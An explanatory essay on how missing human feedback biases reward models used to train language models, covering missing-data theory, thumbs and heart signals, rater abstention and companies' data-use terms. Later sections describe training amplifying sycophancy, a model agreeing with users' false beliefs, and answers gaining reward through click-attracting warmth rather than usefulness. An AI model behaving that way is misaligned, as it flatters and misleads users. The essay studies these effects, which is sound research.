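# Informative missingness in human feedback data for training language models

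## How feedback trains a language model, and what it means for feedback to be missing

Data are informatively missing when the chance that a value is absent depends on what the value would have been. This problem arises in language model training because developers rely partly on feedback, meaning human judgments of the models' answers, and most answers never receive any. Paid raters skip tasks, users read an answer and leave without rating it, and some conversations never reach a rater. If the judged answers were a random sample of all answers, the missing feedback would only reduce precision. When the sample isn't random, the data reflect who gives feedback and on what occasions as much as which answers are good.

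### From a prompt to a reward model

A newly built language model predicts how a text continues, which is not always what a user asks it to do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train it to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the method its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they built OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as a score. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a separate set of 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored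 the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored higher.

Developers usually add a penalty to that last step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a version in which training maximises the language model's average score minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour departs from that of the starting model. Without the penalty, the model can drift into answers that exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Those weaknesses still matter when the penalty is used, because the model is still trained to raise its score.

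In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They found that in some domains people could compare two clips more easily than score one. According to Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, from his course on RLHF, nearly everyone still trains on comparisons, reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer.

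The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. Write $s(x,a)$ for the score of answer $a$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b \mid x)=\sigma\big(s(x,a)-s(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which comes to the same thing as minimising a log loss. For one comparison with winner $w$ and loser $l$ the loss is

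$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,w)-s(x,l)\big).$$

If the winner's score is already 2 higher than the loser's, the loss is 0.13 and training barely changes the scores. If it is 2 lower, the loss is 2.13 and training changes them a good deal.

The fit to the data depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change it, as Liu and colleagues point out. In statistical terms, comparisons *identify* differences but not levels. Given the model's assumptions, unlimited comparisons would show how far one answer is ahead of another, but not whether either is good, because a comparison produces a winner even when both answers are bad.

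A thumbs-up or thumbs-down concerns a single answer and calls for a different loss. Let $Y$ be 1 if the person is satisfied and 0 if not, and let $p(x,a)$ be the model's estimate of the chance that $Y=1$. The yes/no classification loss, or binary cross-entropy, is

$$-\big[\,Y\log p(x,a)+(1-Y)\log(1-p(x,a))\,\big].$$

An estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 when the person was satisfied and 2.30 when the person was not. For a group of answers that the model cannot distinguish, the estimate with the lowest average loss is the share of those answers labeled 1.

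Companies do train on such signals. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message, and used it alongside a Bradley–Terry model of annotators' comparisons (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025).

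Developers would like to minimise a loss that averages over every prompt and answer and uses each user's true preference. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the ideal loss. The loss they can compute from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings averages only over the answers that users rated. Unrated answers are left out of the sum, and nothing in the training run shows that they are missing.

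Missing feedback is also hard to see in heart reactions, because there is no "no heart" button. Han and colleagues labelled an answer 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not, so they counted a lack of response as negative feedback. Wang and colleagues treat a positive signal, such as copying an answer, as the product of whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was disposed to act. A zero can then come from a user who disliked the answer or from one who liked it but did nothing. People often copy a good reply to a factual question but rarely copy open-ended chat, even when they enjoy it, so the meaning of a zero also depends on the kind of conversation.

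### Three kinds of missing feedback

The feedback indicator $R$ is 1 if an item received usable feedback and 0 if it did not. An item's feedback propensity is the probability that $R=1$, given the item's features and possibly the judgment itself. Statisticians classify missing data by what this probability depends on. In the definitions below, $Z$ is everything the developer has recorded about the item (topic, language, length, time of day), and $Y$ is the judgment, whether or not anyone gave it.

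Feedback is *missing completely at random* if the propensity is the same for every item, whatever $Z$ and $Y$ are. This happens, for example, when a server fault unrelated to the conversations loses one label in a hundred. The remaining labels are then a random sample of all the labels.

Feedback is *missing at random* if the propensity depends on recorded facts and not further on the unseen judgment:

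$$P(R=1\mid Z,Y)=P(R=1\mid Z).$$

Suppose a company sends its raters fewer coding chats than other chats, because raters who can read code are expensive, but chooses at random within each group and records which chats were about code. The data then contains few coding chats, but the rated ones resemble the unrated ones.

Feedback is *missing not at random* if the propensity still depends on $Y$ after conditioning on the recorded facts. The standard case is that unhappy users click more often than happy ones in conversations that otherwise look the same in the log. This is also called "informative missingness", because the absence of feedback is evidence about the missing judgment.

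This classification goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*. That paper never uses the term "missing completely at random". It pairs "missing at random" with a second condition, "observed at random", as Seaman, Galati and colleagues report in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (2013). They also found that Rubin's "missing at random" concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, while most later authors mean every pattern that could have occurred. A developer whose pipeline will produce new patterns needs the later, stronger version.

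According to Rubin, an analyst using a likelihood-based method may ignore the process that made the data go missing when the data are missing at random and the parameters of that process are distinct from those of the data. Likelihood-based methods include fitting a reward model with either of the losses above. Rubin's result applies only to analyses that take the recorded facts into account, so it does not cover a plain average.

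In the coding example, suppose half of all chats are about code, and 60% of those satisfy the user, compared with 90% of the others. True satisfaction is then 75%. If the company has raters judge 1% of the coding chats and 4% of the rest, coding chats make up only a fifth of the judged chats, and average satisfaction among the judged chats is 84%. If the topic of each chat is recorded, the company can easily correct this by computing satisfaction separately for each group and weighting the two rates equally, which gives 75%.

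If the topic column is deleted, the judgments are no longer missing at random, even though the users, the raters and the sampling are unchanged. A satisfied chat has a 2.8% chance of a judgment and a dissatisfied one 1.6%, because dissatisfaction is more common in the undersampled topic, and no remaining column accounts for the difference. The statistician Stef van Buuren makes the same point in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* with a weighing scale that fails more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones. The data are missing at random if the analyst knows the surface and can assume that failures within each type of surface happen purely by chance.

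The kind of missingness depends on what the log records as well as on how people behave, which can help a developer. If unhappy users tend to rephrase their question and ask again, and the log records this, then the recorded rephrasing explains part of the link between unhappiness and clicking. If it explained the whole link, feedback would be missing at random. That is a strong assumption, and click data alone cannot confirm it.

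### How 80% satisfied becomes 44% positive

Take a chatbot that satisfies 80% of its users. Of the satisfied users 1% click thumbs-up, and of the dissatisfied 5% click thumbs-down. The negative-to-positive feedback ratio, $k$, says how many times likelier a dissatisfied person is to give feedback than a satisfied one, and here it is 5. Out of 100,000 users, 80,000 are satisfied and leave 800 thumbs-up. The other 20,000 leave 1,000 thumbs-down. The share of positive thumbs is

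$$\frac{0.80\times 0.01}{0.80\times 0.01+0.20\times 0.05}=\frac{0.008}{0.008+0.010}\approx 44\%.$$

A product that pleases four in five users can look on its dashboard as if it displeases most of them, even when all the feedback is honest and entered correctly.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. True satisfaction has odds of 80 to 20, or 4. Dividing by $k$ gives odds of 0.8, which is a share of 44%. The overall click rate cancels out, so the click rates affect the result only through their ratio. A redesign that doubled clicking in both groups, to 2% and 10%, would leave the share at 44%. So would one that got every dissatisfied user and a fifth of the satisfied ones to click, even though 36% of all users would then be giving feedback.

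Collecting more data does not help either. The 1,800 thumbs from 100,000 users give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 47%. Ten million users would supply 180,000 thumbs and narrow the interval to between 44.2% and 44.7%. The extra data reduce the sampling noise, which makes the estimate look more reliable, but it is still off by 36 points. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) explain in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that the average thumb estimates $E[Y\mid R=1]$, satisfaction among those who give feedback, when the quantity of interest is $E[Y]$, satisfaction among everyone. More thumbs bring the estimate closer to $E[Y\mid R=1]$.

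The developer also cannot infer the share of satisfied users from the thumbs without knowing $k$. A chatbot with 44% satisfied users and $k=1$ gets 44% positive ratings, as does one with 96% satisfied users and $k=30$. With suitable click rates, all of these chatbots produce the same counts of thumbs-up, thumbs-down and silence, so the counts alone do not identify satisfaction.

As an example of the distortion in practice, Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose raw feedback suggested 34% quality, against a "recovered" 83%. In the simple arithmetic above, that gap would require a $k$ of about 9.5. The 83% deserves some caution because it is a corrected estimate from their own earlier filing on the correction method, not an independent judgment of every conversation.

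### Wrong feedback and unrepresentative people

Feedback can also be recorded incorrectly. A user who means to press thumbs-up but hits thumbs-down leaves a record with $R=1$ and the wrong $Y$. If all users of the chatbot above gave feedback and 5% of them hit the wrong thumb at random, the dashboard would show 77% positive instead of 80%. Random misclicks pull the figure towards 50%, but they don't move it past 50% as long as fewer than half the clicks are wrong. Missing feedback can, as when unequal propensities lowered the same chatbot's figure from 80% to 44%.

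Christiano and colleagues kept the two problems apart in their design. For error, they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers uniformly at random and built that into the probability model. For absence, they let raters declare that they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the database. The error got a term in the model and the absence got none. (Pairs that raters called equally good did go in, counted half for each side.)

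Feedback data also depends on who is asked. The InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues write that the group "is clearly not representative" of the people who will use the models or be affected by them. Even if those contractors had judged every answer without error, the complete table would still hold the preferences of only about 40 people. Everyone else's judgments could be treated as missing data, but then most people would have a feedback propensity of exactly zero. This violates *overlap*, the condition that every kind of item in the target population has some chance of receiving feedback. If the people left out differ in ways not represented among those asked, reweighting the collected judgments cannot recover the missing ones.

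User feedback has both problems because users choose whether to click thumbs up or down. Their choices determine which answers get rated and who rates them.

### Where the gaps arise

Between an answer and a usable piece of feedback there are four places to lose the judgment.

1. **Nobody is ever shown the conversation.** Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out the models, and none from customers running the models in production. They also kept at most 200 prompts per user and filtered the training prompts for personal information. Consent draws a line too: according to the Transparency Hub that Anthropic (2026) maintains, the user data in Claude Sonnet 5.5's training mix, if there is any, may come from people who sent in feedback or reported a bug, or who expressly agreed to let the company train on it.

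2. **A paid rater sees the answer and does not judge it.** OpenAI asked the InstructGPT contractors to skip inputs where the task was very unclear, and generally to skip evaluations that called for expertise they lacked. Pairs of clips that raters declared impossible to compare belong here as well.

3. **Someone judges the answer and the developer discards the judgment.** Companies that buy comparisons from a data vendor typically receive them in weekly batches, and they expect to throw out a larger share of the early ones because of quality problems, as Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes.

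4. **The user leaves the answer unjudged.** This is much the largest gap by count. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a heart, which leaves some 999 in every 1,000 without one.

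## What each kind of gap does to a reward model

The damage to a reward model depends less on how many judgments are missing than on what the feedback propensity varies with. A model can still rank answers correctly when 999 of every 1,000 judgments are missing, and can rank them wrongly when only one in ten is. For example, suppose 52% of raters prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, but a fifth of them run out of time before submitting, while everyone who prefers $b$ finishes. About 10% of the judgments are then missing, and $b$ wins by 48 to 42. The feedback propensity may vary with the prompt and answers, the verdict, how close the comparison feels, or who is judging.

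### Feedback that depends only on the prompt and the answers

Suppose raters skip long programs more often than recipes. Among people shown the same prompt and the same two answers, however, those who would choose $a$ are exactly as likely to submit a judgment as those who would choose $b$. Let $Y=1$ mean that the rater prefers $a$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(Y=1\mid x,a,b,R=1)=P(Y=1\mid x,a,b)\,\frac{P(R=1\mid Y=1,x,a,b)}{P(R=1\mid x,a,b)}=P(Y=1\mid x,a,b).$$

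The fraction equals 1 because the propensity does not depend on the verdict. If 70% of all raters prefer $a$, then so do 70% of the raters who submit, whether 90% of raters submit or only 1%. With enough data, a reward model that can represent the preference for every pair learns the same scores it would have learned from complete feedback.

King and Zeng (2001) note in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression estimates stay consistent when researchers sample at random within categories of the explanatory variables. The same is true of a Bradley–Terry model whose score is linear in some features because, as Liu and colleagues point out, fitting such a model is a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features.

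Overlap is still necessary because a reward model can only extrapolate on prompts that no rater sees. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) assumes that labels are missing at random and that there is overlap, meaning every pair has a positive chance of selection. It warns that the data may not identify the ranking if either assumption fails.

The harder condition to meet is that the model can represent every preference. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one number, so with three answers it has only two free differences to fit three win rates. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) constructs an example where this leads to the wrong ranking. Answers A, B and C have true qualities 2, 1 and 0, but raters notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the other differences. At one setting of the example, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer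 A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, yet if the three pairs are equally common in the data, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, because it then orders answers by their overall win rate, which is 64% for B and 60% for A.

The fitted order depends on how common each pair is, so gaps can change it. Suppose a company issues the A–B comparison three times as often as either of the others, and the fit puts A first when feedback is complete. If raters skip two in three of the A–B comparisons, regardless of which answer they would have chosen, the three pairs come back in equal numbers and B takes first place. Xing shows that, for weak preferences, the fitted scores are a least-squares compromise among the observed log-odds, with each pair weighted by its share of the data, so the model fits best where labels are dense.

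Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose training a preference model instead, which takes both answers at once and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. It can represent 60%, 60% and 88% at once, so removing some of the A–B comparisons would make one of the three estimates noisier but leave all three correct on average. They also prove that the best Bradley–Terry model correctly predicts each answer's average win rate against the sampled answers, so its scores change when the mix of opponents changes.

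The contrast has limits, because their theorem applies only to preferences that a Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce exactly. When the model can reproduce them, the mix of opponents makes no difference. They also concede that a preference model with limited capacity or data will be more accurate where examples are plentiful. Still, a Bradley–Terry model is likely to misfit real preferences to some extent. If it fit exactly, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would sum to zero, but in the three-answer example they sum to 2. Xing looked for such loops in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two language models, and found more than sampling noise would produce.

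### Feedback that depends on the verdict

For a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, let $r_1$ be the feedback propensity of satisfied people and $r_0$ that of dissatisfied people. Among those who click, the odds of a positive label are the true odds multiplied by $r_1/r_0$. In logarithms,

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x,a,R=1)}{P(Y=0\mid x,a,R=1)}=\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x,a)}{P(Y=0\mid x,a)}+\log\frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

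The negative-to-positive feedback ratio $k$ is $r_0/r_1$, so the shift equals $-\log k$. At $k=5$ the shift is −1.61, which turned 80% satisfaction into 44% positive thumbs.

Political scientists sometimes create this shift on purpose. King and Zeng had 303,814 records, each covering a pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 of them were wars. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful cases. This multiplies the odds of war by the same factor in every record. In a logistic regression, that factor changes only the constant term, not the estimated effects of the other variables. The researchers can also undo the shift because they chose the sampling rates, whereas a chatbot's $r_1$ and $r_0$ are set by its users' choices and aren't recorded.

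A developer may not need to know $k$, because training a language model means choosing among answers to the same prompt. If $k$ is 5 for all of those answers, their log-odds all fall by 1.61, so their order and the differences between them stay the same. This also holds if $k$ varies by kind of prompt, such as 5 for medical questions and 2 for jokes, provided the reward model can learn a separate shift for each kind.

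The developer's choice of score does matter. Suppose two answers satisfy 95% and 90% of users. With $k=5$, their positive shares are 79% and 64%, so if the score is the estimated probability, a 5-point lead becomes a 15-point lead. The order is still right, but training will favour the better answer about three times as strongly as it should.

The more serious problem arises when $k$ differs between answers to the same prompt. Imagine a plain answer and a warm one that each satisfy 80% of users. People who dislike the plain answer readily click thumbs-down, which gives it $k=5$. People who dislike the warm answer feel rude complaining, and those who like it enjoy saying so, which gives it $k=0.5$. The plain answer gets 44% positive feedback and the warm one 89%. On the log-odds scale, the warm answer leads by $\log 10$, or 2.3, entirely because of who clicks. To match it, the plain answer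 would have to satisfy about 98% of its users. A reward model cannot distinguish this lead from a real difference in quality. People's readiness to click could plausibly vary with an answer's tone both for Meta's heart reactions and for the thumbs ratings that OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

King and Zeng warn against the same mistake, using the example of a study that compares every liver cancer patient in a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The patients have cancer, but they have also sought care, found the right specialist and taken the right tests, so anything connected with seeking care will look connected with cancer. In the chatbot example, warmth is connected with clicking, so it looks connected with quality.

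Comparisons can be distorted in the same way. Suppose raters split evenly between a long answer and a short one, but those who prefer the long one take more time to decide and so submit less often. If 60% of them submit, against 90% of those who prefer the short one, the short answer wins 60 to 40. If length shifts the log-odds in a regular way, so that each answer in effect has a fixed handicap, a Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly by adding the handicap to the score. Xing shows this for any bias of that form, and a developer checking the model's fit would see nothing wrong. Xing also proves that if the biases can take any value, *any* set of scores is compatible with any set of choice frequencies. Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger reward model would help.

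### Silence recorded as "no"

When a developer labels every answer without a heart or a copy as 0, a label of 1 requires a person who liked the answer *and* acted on it. Let $q(x,a)$ be the share of people who like the answer and $r_1(x,a)$ the share of those people who act. The chance of a positive label is

$$P(\text{label}=1\mid x,a)=q(x,a)\,r_1(x,a),$$

and this product is what the classification loss teaches the model to predict.

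Suppose a factual answer pleases 90% of its readers, and one in a thousand of those it pleases leaves a heart. Its chance of a positive label is $0.9\times0.001=0.0009$. If a friendly farewell pleases 70% of its readers, and four in a thousand of those leave a heart, its chance is $0.7\times0.004=0.0028$, about three times as high. The farewell would score higher than this factual answer as long as it pleased more than 22.5% of its readers. At 70%, it would score higher even than a factual answer that pleased every reader.

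Propensity can easily outweigh quality in this product, because quality can vary so little. An answer that pleases all its readers scores only twice as high as one that pleases half of them, but readers' readiness to click a heart could well differ tenfold between a tax question and a birthday poem.

If the propensity depended only on the prompt, the answers to each prompt would stay in the same order, because their scores would all be multiplied by the same number. Answers to a tax question, for example, would all score very low. But a language model can add a friendly farewell to its tax answer. If the farewell makes people more likely to click without making the answer more useful, the reward model will still score the answer higher.

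Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this coding in a simulation. They took three public datasets in which every answer already had a rating, reduced the ratings to good and bad, and gave each answer a random chance of being "copied". Only good answers that were copied kept a positive label, and all others became 0. They then tested a model trained on these labels against the original ratings, using $R^2$, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The model scored 0.12 on HelpSteer, 0.15 on UltraFeedback and 0.55 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

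Those figures probably overstate the harm to rankings. $R^2$ also penalises a model for getting the overall level wrong, and a model trained on mostly missing positives will do that even where it orders the answers perfectly. The researchers also chose the propensities. The simulation does show that the damage grows as more good answers go without feedback. When users copied 90% of good answers, the simple coding trailed the corrected method on UltraFeedback by about 0.10 in $R^2$, but when they copied only 10%, it trailed by about 0.65. The rarity of hearts on Meta's chatbot suggests that real products are towards the low end of that range, where the damage is greater.

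### Close comparisons that nobody judges

Raters often abstain because two answers seem about equally good. To see the effect, suppose each rater feels a difference equal to the true score difference $d$ plus random noise from a logistic distribution. If everyone had to choose, the better answer would win with probability $\sigma(d)$, exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. Now let raters abstain whenever the difference they feel is smaller than a threshold $t$ in either direction. They choose the better answer with probability $\sigma(d-t)$ and the worse one with probability $\sigma(-d-t)$. A developer who drops the abstentions and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the rest recovers

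$$d_{\text{observed}}=\log\frac{\sigma(d-t)}{\sigma(-d-t)}.$$

With $d=1$ and $t=1$, half the raters choose the better answer, 12% choose the worse one and 38% abstain. The better answer gets 81% of the recorded choices, compared with 73% if nobody had abstained, which implies a difference of 1.43 instead of the true 1. Other true differences give the following values at the same threshold.

| True difference | Share who would prefer the better answer | Share who abstain | Better answer's share of recorded choices | Implied difference |
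|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 44% | 67% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 73% | 38% | 81% | 1.43 |
| 2 | 88% | 22% | 94% | 2.74 |
| 3 | 95% | 10% | 98% | 3.89 |

This is the same log-odds shift. When the true difference is 1, people who lean towards the better answer submit a choice 68% of the time, and those who lean towards the worse one do so 44% of the time. The implied difference is therefore too large by 0.43, the logarithm of the ratio of these two rates.

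Abstention doesn't change the order of the answers, so a developer who only wants a ranking loses little. But it does make the reward model overconfident, especially on topics where raters abstain most. If the threshold rises to 2, as it might on a topic where raters feel unsure of themselves, 68% abstain at a true difference of 1 and the implied difference grows to 1.74. On a topic where nobody abstains, the implied difference stays at 1.

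All of this assumes that a comparison feels close because the two answers are close in quality. Xing separates that case from one in which the difference is large but hard to see, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. A rater who pays little attention to the relevant evidence chooses almost at random, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the near-even split assigns the two answers nearly equal scores. The number of labels needed to identify the better answer grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention quadruples it.

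With hidden differences, the effect of abstention depends on who abstains. Suppose answer $a$ is fluent but wrong and answer $b$ is clumsy but right. 30% of raters notice that something is off in $a$ and would choose $b$. The other 70% notice nothing, and 60% of them would choose $a$. If everyone votes, $b$ wins by 58 to 42. If the 30% abstain because they cannot confirm the error, $a$ wins by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. If the 70% abstain instead, every vote goes to $b$. An instruction to abstain when unsure could produce either result, depending on which group feels unsure.

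### Groups that want different things

So far the propensity has varied with the answer or the verdict. It can also vary with the person. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and each person is perfectly consistent. The first group answers 40% of requests for feedback and the second 90%. The recorded preferences split as

$$0.60\times0.40=0.24\quad\text{against}\quad0.40\times0.90=0.36.$$

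Long answers get 60% of the feedback, the exact reverse of the true split.

If the developer has recorded which group each person belongs to, they can count each group at its true share, as with the undersampled coding chats, and restore the 60–40 majority. If the log doesn't record the group, the feedback is missing not at random, with $r_1=0.4$ for people who prefer short answers and $r_0=0.9$ for the rest.

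A preference model doesn't protect against this. The advantage Munos and colleagues describe concerns how the *answers* were chosen, and their analysis assumes that the judges are drawn at random from the population. Trained on these users, a preference model will learn that 40% prefer short answers.

When opinion is finely balanced, small differences in how often people give feedback can matter. Munos and colleagues describe three answers and three types of people. The first type prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. None has a preference on the other pairs. If the first type is slightly rarer than the other two, answer 1 gets the highest score and a model trained purely for reward always gives it. If the first type is slightly more common, the model always gives answer 2. Munos and colleagues attribute this switch to the make-up of the population,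 but it also occurs with three groups of equal size if the first gives feedback slightly less or slightly more often than the others. The Nash solution, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats, changes only gradually as the proportions shift.

### How training enlarges a small error

When training maximises the score minus a penalty for departing from the starting model, the ideal solution for each prompt is

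$$\pi(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{\beta s(x,a)},$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's probabilities, $s$ is the learned score and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. A weaker penalty means a larger $\beta$. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt cancels out, which is why a shared log-odds shift does no harm when the score is on the log-odds scale. Multiplying all the scores by 1.43 has the same effect as raising $\beta$ by 43%, so the overconfidence caused by abstention makes training more aggressive than the developer intended.

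Suppose a starting model's answers to some prompt are all equally good. A reward model scores 99% of them correctly but overrates the other 1% by 3 points, perhaps because they end in a way that gets hearts. Its average error on the starting model's answers is 0.03 points. After training, the overrated kind makes up 17% of the model's answers at $\beta=1$, 80% at $\beta=2$ and nearly 99% at $\beta=3$. The reward model's average error on the trained model's answers is therefore 0.5, 2.4 and almost 3 points, respectively.

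Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In the same example, a single answer has a 1% chance of being the overrated kind, while the highest-scoring of 100 has a 63% chance.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with the weight $e^{\beta s}$ among the starting model's answers, where $s$ is an answer's reward model score and $\beta$ is how strongly training favors high scores. When $\beta$ is small, the trait becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. When $\beta$ is large, a few answers with extreme scores can dominate the correlation and even reverse its direction. The amount of change also depends on the starting model, and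 a trait that this model never shows cannot become more common, however highly the reward model scores it.

They tested the prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. They added a user's mistaken view to each of a set of factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When they picked the best-scoring of $N$ samples, agreement rose with $N$ on those questions and fell on the others.

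This is good evidence for the amplification, but it does not show where the reward models' tilt came from. Shapira and colleagues attribute such tilts to raters who favour agreement, which is a bias in the judgments people give rather than in which judgments are missing. But their result about training does not depend on how the scores arose, so it applies equally to a tilt caused by missing feedback.

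Some of the amplification would occur even with perfect feedback. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a case where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A reward model that captures this exactly scores the first answer slightly higher, and a language model trained without a penalty for moving away from its starting point then gives that answer every time. A penalty softens this but also preserves some of the starting model's leanings. In the example of users who want short or long answers, a model that starts out writing both equally often and is trained on a 60–40 split with $\beta=10$ ends up writing the favoured kind about 98% of the time. Complete feedback would favour short answers, but the feedback that people actually gave favours long ones, so the 60% who prefer short answers almost never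 get them.

Amplification can also act on an error that hardly appears in the data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to people who disagree. Their construction works, for example, if answer $c$ has a usefulness of 1 for 95% of users, $a$ about 0.22 and $b$ 0. For the other 5%, $b$ has a usefulness of 1 and the others 0. Users pick an answer with a usefulness of 0 over one with a usefulness of 1 only 1% of the time. If asked to compare $a$ and $b$ directly, about 70% of all users would choose $a$.

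Now suppose $c$ turns up in the comparisons 100 times as often as $a$ or $b$. Almost everything the reward model learns about $a$ and $b$ then comes from how they do against $c$. Against $c$, $a$ wins 5.0% of the time, while a few devoted supporters raise $b$'s win rate to 5.9%, so $b$ gets the higher score. Only about one comparison in 200 sets $a$ against $b$ directly, so getting that pair wrong adds very little to the model's loss.

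The mistake matters if the starting model almost never writes $c$ and the penalty keeps it from learning to. That leaves only $a$ and $b$, and training moves the model towards $b$, even though its average usefulness is 0.05 and that of $a$ is 0.21. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can grow exponentially with the sharpness of people's choices. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the loss has no upper limit. Raters can create such dependence in the data by skipping some pairs more than others. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons would give little warning, because only one in 200 comparisons collected in the same way would pair $a$ with $b$.

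## Conversations that no rater ever sees

A conversation can yield usable feedback only if the developer is allowed to keep it and chooses to collect judgments on it. The conversations that meet both conditions form the *sampling frame*. The *target population* is the set of conversations that the reward model should score accurately, usually all those the language model will have. The difference is easy to miss because conversations outside the frame tend not to appear in the training log, even as rows with an empty label.

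### Comparing the frame with the model's real work

A developer can measure much of the gap without reading the missing conversations. It can use server logs to count requests by product, language and length, even where nobody is allowed to use the text. Some topic counts may be possible too, because according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as updated in October 2026, users' settings do not control whether Google processes their chats into anonymised data. The developer then groups both sets of conversations by these features and divides each group's share of the frame by its share of the target population.

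Suppose a model has 400,000 conversations with business customers and 600,000 with consumers in a week, and contracts exclude all the business conversations from the sampling frame. Code accounts for 60% of business conversations and 20% of consumer ones.

| Cell | Share of all conversations | Share of the frame | Ratio | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, code | 24% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
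| Business, other | 16% | 0% | 0 | 90% |
| Consumer, code | 12% | 20% | 1.67 | 80% |
| Consumer, other | 48% | 80% | 1.67 | 90% |

True satisfaction is 79%, but the developer would see 88% even if every consumer in the frame gave feedback. The developer can obtain the first four columns, but not the top two entries of the last column.

### What the companies' terms let in

Business conversations are often excluded from training by default. OpenAI does not train by default on inputs or outputs from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which lets other software call its models, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic has the same default for Claude for Work and its API, according to the commercial version of its *Is my data used for model training?* In its privacy hub for Workspace, its office software, Google rules out both human review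 and training outside the customer's domain without permission.

Some business customers do share data, but they are unlikely to be typical. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes free usage for some organisations that share their traffic, up to a million tokens (word fragments) a day on the larger models. The offer should appeal most to customers who watch their costs. An owner can also choose which projects to share, and might include a test project but leave out the one that handles patients' records. Accounts for which OpenAI retains no data cannot opt in.

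When an owner turns on feedback sharing in the Playground, members see a thumbs-down button, but the page doesn't mention a thumbs-up button. If thumbs-down is the only option, satisfied users there have no way to record their approval, so their feedback propensity is zero.

The consumer terms differ mainly in the setting that governs ordinary chats. The terms for Claude come from the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

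| Company | Ordinary chats | Temporary chats | What feedback changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | Does not train on them | A thumb lets it train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | May train on them if the user allows it | Does not train on them | With a thumb, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
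| Google | May train on them while "Keep activity" is on | Does not train on them | With "Keep activity" off, feedback lets it use that feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |

So clicking a thumb can change what the company may use, as well as record a judgment. The same is true for Anthropic's commercial customers. A thumb makes an otherwise excluded conversation available for training, although the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can turn the buttons off. These rules should be cited with dates because their published wording changes. The version of OpenAI's page dated March 13, 2026 has no sentence about thumbs clicked after an opt-out, though this doesn't show whether the practice was different then.

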